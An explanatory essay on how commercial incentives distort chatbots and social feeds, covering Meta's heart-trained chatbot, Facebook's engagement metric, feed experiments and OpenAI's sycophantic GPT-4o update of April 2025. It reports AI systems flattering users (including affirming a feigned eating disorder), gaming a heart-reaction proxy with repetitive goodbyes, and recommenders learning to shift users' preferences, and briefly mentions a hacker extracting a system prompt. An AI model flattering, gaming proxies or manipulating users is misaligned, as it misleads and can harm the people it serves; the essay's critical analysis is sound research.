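# How commercial incentives can distort what AI models do and what their users believe

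## What the concern is and how a company's aims reach a model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The companies that sell chatbots earn money from subscriptions, contracts with other businesses and, in some cases, advertising, and they answer to investors who expect growth. Researchers, journalists and some former employees of these companies worry that pursuing this money changes how the models behave and, as a result, what users come to believe.

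Commercial incentives can distort a model even when the company has no intention of manipulating its customers, and this version of the concern is more defensible than one that assumes bad intent. A company can't directly observe whether a conversation left someone better off, so it measures something else, such as approving clicks or engagement, meaning how much people use the product (daily users, time spent, return visits). If it then adjusts the model to raise that measure, the model will favor the measure over users' interests wherever the two conflict, even if every engineer on the project sincerely wants to help people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on models that compete for customers and voters, gives a reason why the company might not correct this drift. The company keeps the profits from a more persuasive model, while the public bears most of the harm from any deception unless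 a court finds the company liable.

The security writer Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, blames chatbots' flattery on "corporate for-profit decisions" and says the technology itself doesn't require it. He is right that companies decide what to train for. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) notes that people in general like to hear that they are right. A charity that trained a chatbot on its users' approval would therefore probably end up with some flattery too. Profit matters mainly because it gives companies a reason to measure approval and usage and makes it expensive to stop pursuing them.

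Commercial pressure could distort a model's behaviour, its values or its users' beliefs, and evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. Behaviour is what the model writes in a given setting. A hidden instruction to recommend one hotel chain changes behaviour only until the instruction is deleted. Values here are dispositions that guide a model's choices across many situations. A model with a trained disposition to please, for example, might praise bad code, bad poems and bad legal arguments without any instruction to do so. Users' beliefs do not simply follow the model's behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that favoured agreement with the user over a balanced answer, made the average participant's behaviour less polarised.

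### How companies train, choose and instruct a chatbot

Developers first make a base model by repeatedly adjusting a program to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The base model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it is not yet an assistant and may well follow a question with more questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next two steps. Engineers first train the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

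A reward signal is just a score, and it can come from many places. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. Because people cannot score every response by hand, a company will often train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score that people would have given. In the simplest scheme the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

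$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where each $r$ is one signal and each $w$ is the weight the company gives it. The weights matter as much as the signals do, since adding a new signal dilutes all the old ones.

This process yields several candidate models, from which the company picks one. OpenAI runs offline tests on fixed sets of questions (mathematics, coding, general conversation), safety checks, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judge how a candidate feels to use. It then runs a small A/B test, giving some users the candidate and others the existing version, and compares their ratings and usage patterns. Usage data can therefore shape a model even if it never enters the reward, because a company that repeatedly keeps whichever candidate people use most is optimising for usage, though more slowly than if it rewarded usage directly.

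Finally, the operator instructs the model through a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user usually can't see. An operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the underlying model. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery of a faulty GPT-4o update while it prepared to withdraw the update.

### Four routes for commercial aims

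A commercial aim can reach a model through the reward signal. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained a version of its Llama model to write replies that users would mark with a heart.

A company's aims can also reach a model when the company chooses which candidate version to release. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI released the version of ChatGPT that A/B testers preferred and came back to daily, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had said it felt off, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

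A company's aims can also reach a model through its instructions and the product's design. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that could tilt its retirement advice towards actively managed funds and away from index funds through emphasis and omission alone. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A model picks each word according to probabilities that depend on the user's question and the words so far, and an undisclosed commercial policy can shift those probabilities. The favoured brand becomes more likely to appear, but its competitors still can, and no single answer looks like an advertisement. To detect this, an outsider would have to ask the same question in many phrasings and look for a brand that keeps coming up. Even that wouldn't prove commercial influence, because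 there is no agreed neutral answer to compare with and a model can lean towards a product for reasons unrelated to money. Both papers analyse what is technically possible, and neither shows that a particular company does it.

A chatbot's design can influence users through more than its recommendations. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, group manipulative chatbot patterns by whether they affect what users believe, how long and how often they use the chatbot, or what they decide. OpenAI has publicly promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise appears in its explanation of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It does much less to prevent unintended distortion from a measure that drifts away from what it was meant to track, and it does not bind other businesses that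 build on OpenAI's models.

The last route is competition, which can put a company that holds back at a disadvantage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from employees that in October 2025, two months after OpenAI released a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If users leave the company that flatters less, that company loses income and its rivals set the norm. But competition does not always encourage flattery. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" that December, he postponed other projects, including advertising, to work on the core product, Fortune (2025) reported. He asked for improvements in speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday. Users have obvious reasons to want at least the first two.

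### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Hearts, ratings and return visits are proxies: measurable quantities that stand in for what the company really wants, or says it wants. The standard warning about proxies bears the name of the British economist Charles Goodhart, and its usual wording is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. A small formula shows why. Write the measured score of a reply as

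$$M = V + E$$

where $V$ is the reply's real value to the user and $E$ is everything else that moves the score, such as a cheerful tone or a compliment. In ordinary data $E$ may be little more than noise, and then $M$ tracks $V$ well. Training, however, favours whatever raises $M$, and a gain in $E$ counts for exactly as much as a gain in $V$. Once further gains in $V$ become hard to find, cheap gains in $E$ take over. Under enough pressure the model may lose some $V$ in exchange for more $E$.

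Whether a proxy is bad depends on what the product is for. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made the app more engaging. In the basic version of the method, the researchers counted a reply as good if the user wrote back. They trained a reward model on these labels, had the chatbot draft several replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention (the share of users who come back after a set number of days) rose by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues argue that engagement is the right target for a chatbot meant to entertain. That is fair for entertainment, but when someone wants a tax question answered, a long conversation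 may mean that the chatbot failed.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows Goodhart's law at work in a live product. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts a person gave on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. The model was excellent as a passive measure, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with what users actually did across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which was optimised for hearts.

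They then made it a target by training three versions, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The replies became bubblier and included more goodbyes. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so past messages containing "bye" had earned hearts at twice the average rate. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the 0.3 version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn for no reason.

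The 16% measures harm only indirectly, because the helpfulness score is itself a proxy based on the judgement of hired annotators. The needless goodbyes also did little for Meta, which had chosen hearts because they were linked with people coming back, so a badly chosen target can fail both the company and the user. The weight given to hearts mattered a great deal too. Han and colleagues considered the version with the middle weight a healthy balance and saw no repetitive farewells in it.

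### What each source of money rewards

A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether the subscriber sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and every message uses computing power the company must pay for, so the company has more reason to seek renewals than time spent. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI argues that people who get real help will stay subscribed, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. (OpenAI also says there that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.) But renewal depends on how much help subscribers think they are getting. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people preferred the model that validated them unconditionally. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped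 conversing with the chatbot once they felt manipulated, and kept it only for practical tasks. Subscriptions therefore seem to discourage flattery mainly when users notice it.

Business customers probably reward accuracy most reliably, at least where they can check the work, as when a software firm runs the code a model wrote. But the people who read a model's answers don't always work for the business that pays for it. A shop that puts an assistant on its website is paying for sales, and it loses one when the assistant honestly tells a customer they don't need the product.

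Advertising brings a third party into the conversation and creates a conflict of interest, where the best answer for the user differs from the best answer for the company. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisements has reason only to explore the causes, while one funded by them also has reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic makes Claude, earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in making this argument, though the argument is reasonable. The piece adds that even advertisements kept separate from the answers give a company an incentive to get users to spend more time with the assistant and return more often.

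Small changes could bring large rewards. In *ChatGPT се насочва към рекламите, или когато „крайната мярка“ стане бизнес модел*, a Bloomberg column in Bulgarian translation, Olson links an 8% rise in engagement at Meta in the second quarter of 2025 to a 22% jump in advertising revenue. This is a columnist's reading of cause and effect, and prices and targeting also affect revenue. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked at OpenAI on how to build and price models, resigned in the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In *OpenAI está cometiendo los mismos errores que Facebook. Y renuncié*, she expects the first advertisements to follow the company's rules but fears that the income will create strong incentives to override them later, though she does not call advertising unethical.

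Advertising gives companies some reason to keep their assistants honest, because it is hard to sell anything through an assistant that people distrust. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised the problem of trust at Davos in January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). The newspaper advised strong scepticism about his remarks, because Google can subsidise its assistant with the advertising it sells elsewhere.

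Investors pay for expected growth, often years before there is any profit. The Irish Times put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion, against computing commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion over a decade and expected cumulative losses of $143 billion before a first profit around 2029. A company in that position needs numbers that rise every quarter, and user counts are the most readily available. Investors also have reasons to care about honesty, chiefly the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers, but these consequences tend to come late.

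### Five links from incentive to harm

None of this establishes that a given company's incentives have hurt anyone. To show that, a case needs evidence at five links:

1. Incentive: the company stood to gain money, users or investment.
2. Measure: it turned that aim into something it could count or instruct.
3. Change in the model: the measure or instruction altered what the model did.
4. Change in the user: people believed, felt or did something different as a result.
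5. Harm: the difference left them or others worse off.

If each of the five links were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. In the case of Meta's hearts, the first three links are well documented. At the fourth, clicking changed from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues report no measure of what those users came to believe or whether they were worse off.

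## Social media feeds as the earlier example

Social media companies were adjusting software to raise engagement long before chatbots became popular, and researchers have since run large experiments on the effects. Feeds are also easier to study than chatbots, because the software behind a feed only selects and orders posts and doesn't write them.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the software collects posts from accounts the person follows and usually from others. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts what the person would do with each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok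 reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments. In the simplest version, a post's score is a weighted sum of the predicted chances of each action, similar in form to a chatbot's total reward in training. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed, and the person's responses to them become data for later predictions.

A feed's ranking can depend more on the weights given to each kind of response than on what people like. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment is worth 30, whether it is a congratulation or an insult. A photo of a friend's dog, with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment, scores 0.35. A provocative post with a 3% chance of each scores 0.93, so it ranks above the photo even though the person is much less likely to like it.

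### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The probabilities in that example are invented, but the weights of 1 and 30 come from Facebook. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Hagey and Horwitz reviewed internal documents for the Wall Street Journal and found a second motive, which they reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might leave altogether. Facebook made nearly all its money by selling users' attention to advertisers. Metz, who reported on the documents for CNN, writes that the company devised the plan quickly, in December 2017.

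The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text or an emoji reaction (the angry face counted as much as the heart), and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points for how closely the two people were connected. Facebook took an emoji reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

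The change did much of what the company wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. According to one internal memo, people found posts shared by close contacts more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. According to other memos, misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

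The people who wrote the posts adapted as well. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Some of this testimony is self-serving, because BuzzFeed was losing traffic and a party that has turned negative has reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which could explain much of the rise.

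Facebook's response to proposed fixes is better evidence of the commercial incentive. Its data scientists had singled out a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Reducing the boost for civic and health topics cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, its "meaningful social interactions" metric, partly for users' well-being, but within about two years Zuckerberg was unwilling to lower it materially for a change meant to help them.

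A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That was a reasonable reply, but the company's own researchers had made a weaker claim than the one he was rebutting. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. By then the company was testing feeds that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts because, Backstrom said, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics.

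### Serving tastes and changing them

The Facebook case fits a fairly simple account in which the software finds whatever people already respond to and shows them more of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a much stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing its users' preferences to make them more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later statement for the US Senate, Russell listed this kind of manipulation among the risks of existing AI systems.

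As an invented example, suppose a person with mixed interests clicks on 30 of every 100 posts, however well the software chooses, while a committed partisan clicks on 60. Suppose also that seeing 20 partisan posts, and clicking on only two of them, is enough to turn the first person into a partisan. Serving the person's present tastes gets 30 clicks from 100 posts. Converting them gets 2 clicks from the first 20 posts and 48 from the other 80, or 50 in all. Software that maximises only the next click would never start converting them, because each of the first 20 posts is less likely to be clicked than one that suits their present tastes. Software trained on total clicks over a long period could learn to convert people by trial and error, without anyone at the company intending it.

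The argument therefore requires that tastes respond to what people see, that some tastes are easier to serve than others, and that the system optimises over a long enough period to benefit from changing them. It also requires a signal strong enough to learn from, which the forum post disputes. The post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but questions whether current ones do, since any gain from altering someone would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from serving their present preferences. It adds that introducing someone to a video channel they turn out to enjoy changes what they know about, which isn't the same as changing what they want. Russell's account and the post's both predict a feed full of extreme posts, because such posts attract clicks immediately.

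Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turned the argument into a simulation (Russell is one of the co-authors). They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and an item of content as another list $x_t$. The engagement that the user gets from the item is

$$r_t = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

which is large when the item matches the preferences. What the recommender shows at one step also affects $u_{t+1}$, the preferences at the next step. A short-sighted ("myopic") recommender picks items to raise $r_t$ now. A long-horizon recommender maximises the sum of $r_t$ over all the steps, so it can gain by moving $u$ as well as by choosing a better $x$.

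In the simulation, the long-horizon system earned 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one, and drove users into one narrow region of preferences. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same chosen items by users' initial preferences. The myopic system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon system scored −0.08, so the original users would have got nothing from the long-horizon system's choices. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences raised that system's score to 6.21 but cut its engagement by roughly 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

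This shows that the incentive Russell describes can exist. It is little evidence of how real feeds behave, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up where the incentive would have an effect, with users who became easier to predict when they held certain preferences. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses one remedy, which is to make recommenders more short-sighted. That should help, but the short-sighted system in the simulation still changed people's preferences, though by less.

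### What the field experiments found

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

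Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time with the ranked feed, so the feed did better on the company's measure even though users liked its political tweets less. This complicates the idea that a feed just serves existing tastes, because what people respond to can differ from what they say they want. The result isn't evidence for Russell's claim, because Milli and colleagues looked at one moment and did not test whether anyone's preferences changed.

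*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of lasting effects on attitudes, which found almost no effect. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both and less uncivil content on Facebook. After up to three months, their polarisation and political attitudes had not detectably changed.

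Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied a specific kind of post instead. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that re-sorted the feed as it loaded. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. After three days of normal feeds, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

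People who saw fewer of the posts ended the week of re-sorting 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The first figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but had returned to normal by the final survey.

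Neither version significantly changed how much people used X, and the flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. If the result holds generally, a platform could show much less hostility and lose little engagement. But Zuckerberg was worried about company-wide metrics at Facebook, and a loss too small to detect among 1,256 people could still matter to a company with billions of users.

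In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. No other experiment comes as close to testing X's algorithm as users actually encounter it. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among the roughly 3,800 who began on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these views.

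The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. It also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds even if they later went back to chronological order.

### Why the results differ

This habit of following new accounts could plausibly explain the null result of 2020. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and their participants had presumably chosen which accounts to follow under its influence. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched it off, even though that group was larger than the one where switching it on had an effect, so the sample was probably not too small. They can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ in some unmeasured way, such as a stronger desire for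 control, and react differently to the same posts.

The experiments also differed in design and in what they measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current issues but none in partisanship or in hostility towards the other party, much as in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, but by cutting one kind of hostile post by 91%, a much more targeted change than swapping one way of sorting posts for another. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions right after each tweet, when any effect would be largest.

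None of these designs could test whether ranking changes what people write. The experiments changed only their own participants' feeds, so publishers and politicians had no reason to write differently. A Polish voter moved to a chronological feed in 2019 would still have seen that party's posts, 80% of which were negative by its own estimate. Milli and colleagues point out that if ranking had changed what people wrote, both groups in the 2020 experiments would have seen the altered posts, and comparing the groups would have missed the effect.

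Even the clearest finding, from X, does not show that commercial incentives fully account for the change in opinion. X's algorithm selects for engagement, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that its effects also depend on the owner's preferences. Its preference for right-wing content may predate the current owner, Elon Musk, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured such content when the company introduced it in 2016. None of the experiments shows a feed making people more predictable in order to earn more clicks. The results on X could be explained if people clicked on what appealed to them, followed the accounts that posted it and were gradually persuaded.

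### What carries over to chatbots

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions has the same difficulty with proxies. It also has a similar feedback loop, because reactions to today's answers shape later answers. Russell's argument applies only weakly to a chatbot trained on a rating for each reply, which resembles the myopic recommender. It would apply much more strongly to a chatbot trained on whether people were still using it a month later.

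The distortion will probably look different with chatbots, though. Outrage was profitable on Facebook because people argue with each other in public, which generates comments. Someone alone with a chatbot has no one else to argue with and is unlikely to reward an insult, so a similar measure of engagement should favour flattery and charm. Consistent with this, Meta's chatbot trained to earn heart reactions became bubblier and said goodbye too often.

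A feed can also only promote posts that someone has already written, whereas a chatbot writes each answer for one reader, in response to what that reader has just said. Russell (2023) warned in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that a language model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, depending on the conversation so far. Other people can see a misleading post on a public platform and reply to it, but they don't see a chatbot's private answer, and researchers can't easily see it either. The teams that studied X used browser extensions to record what people's feeds contained. A similar study of chatbots would need users to hand over their conversations or the company to share them.

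Chatbots have one advantage over social media feeds, which is that people tell them what they want. Social media platforms, as Milli and colleagues note, rarely find out and have to guess from behaviour. But relying on stated wishes has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common as before.

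## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of the mistake, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees. The public record therefore covers both the model's training and the decision to release it.

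### From training to release

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on users' preferences long before April 2025. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side and asked which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump". Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

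The April update added another reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can also favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

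Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Users liked a version that staff called HH best and came back to it most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language. A test for sycophancy might have settled the disagreement. OpenAI's release process did not include one, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day.

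Users noticed immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a later Journal article reprinted by To Vima. More worryingly, a user feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness and got them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

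By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the company had finished the rollback for free users.

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most conspicuous flattery but left a milder form in the default model.

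### How extra weight on approval can tip a model

OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights it used, but an invented example shows how a small change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the reward combines a score for quality with a score for approval, each between 0 and 1. Someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on quality and 0.6 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has the remaining $1-w$, the total rewards are

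$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.9(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.9 - 0.3w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.95w = 0.6 + 0.35w$$

The two are equal when $w = 0.3/0.65$, or about 46%. Below that the candid answer earns more, and above it the flattering answer does.

Now suppose that quality starts with 60 points of weight and approval with 40, so the candid answer scores 0.78 and the flattering answer 0.74. One team adds a new signal that also tracks approval and gives it 10 points. Approval now has 50 points out of 110, or about 45%, and the candid answer still scores slightly higher. If another team makes a second addition of the same size, approval has 60 points out of 120, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.775 to 0.75. Either addition would have seemed harmless if tested alone. OpenAI suspected an interaction of roughly this kind, although changes to memory and data don't correspond neatly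 to changes in weights.

Even a difference as small as 0.025 in favor of flattery can change a model's tone considerably if it holds across many conversations, because the effect builds up over many updates.

The new reward signal may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who posted that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that message, which told the model to "match the user's vibe", according to Fortune (2025). If the text is genuine, some of the flattery came from an instruction that OpenAI could simply delete. But the training was probably the larger cause. The teams that analyzed HH afterwards concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI wrote that editing the system prompt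 mitigated much of the problem, but it then rolled back the update completely.

### A faulty measure or a commercial choice

OpenAI presents the episode mainly as a failure of measurement, in which its offline tests looked good and its A/B tests did not record the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries described something closer to a choice, in which the company put performance figures ahead of colleagues' objections.

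OpenAI concedes that some expert testers found the model slightly off, and that the company chose to release the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well. It calls this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees say the Model Behavior team set up an internal Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be literally true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results. Otherwise, the employees' account is somewhat more credible, because three people described the channel and OpenAI had an obvious reason to play down a warning it had ignored. But the employees also had their own reasons to say that someone had foreseen the problem.

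The accounts also emphasize usage differently. OpenAI includes "usage patterns" in a general list of what its A/B tests record, but explains the decision by saying that users liked the model. According to the employees, part of HH's appeal was how often people came back.

The new reward signal is weak evidence that the pursuit of money caused the flattery, because thumbs-up data measure whether someone liked an answer rather than revenue. Daily return rates are much closer to what a growing business wants. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 to help it develop products that would make money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned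 daily or weekly had become an important measure.

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People do return to useful tools, so the measure isn't unreasonable, but it counts users who return for praise the same as those who return for help. Neither account includes how much HH raised return rates, how heavily this counted in the decision, or whether anyone estimated its effect on income. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI trusted growth-related figures over its own experts, but not the stronger claim that anyone at the company chose flattery to make money.

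OpenAI first proposed to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people tire of after a few days. It would do less for someone who comes to depend on constant validation and might report being satisfied for months. Judging satisfaction by whether people kept using ChatGPT would also raise the long-horizon problem that Russell described.

Public complaints also forced the rollback, which shows that commercial pressure can work against flattery as well as for it. The A/B testers had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. This may be because testers saw praise for their own ideas, while people on X and Reddit saw screenshots of ChatGPT praising strangers for ridiculous ones. The screenshots also opened private answers to public criticism. This kind of correction only works when the flattery is absurd enough for people to share. OpenAI kept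 GG, whose milder flattery caused less ridicule.

### New launch rules and a cooler model

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations even for small updates. Willison (2025), an independent developer who had found the company's first statement thin, welcomed the fuller account and thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its staff's impressions. The new rules address that mistake directly, but OpenAI still decides when an impression is serious enough to delay a product.

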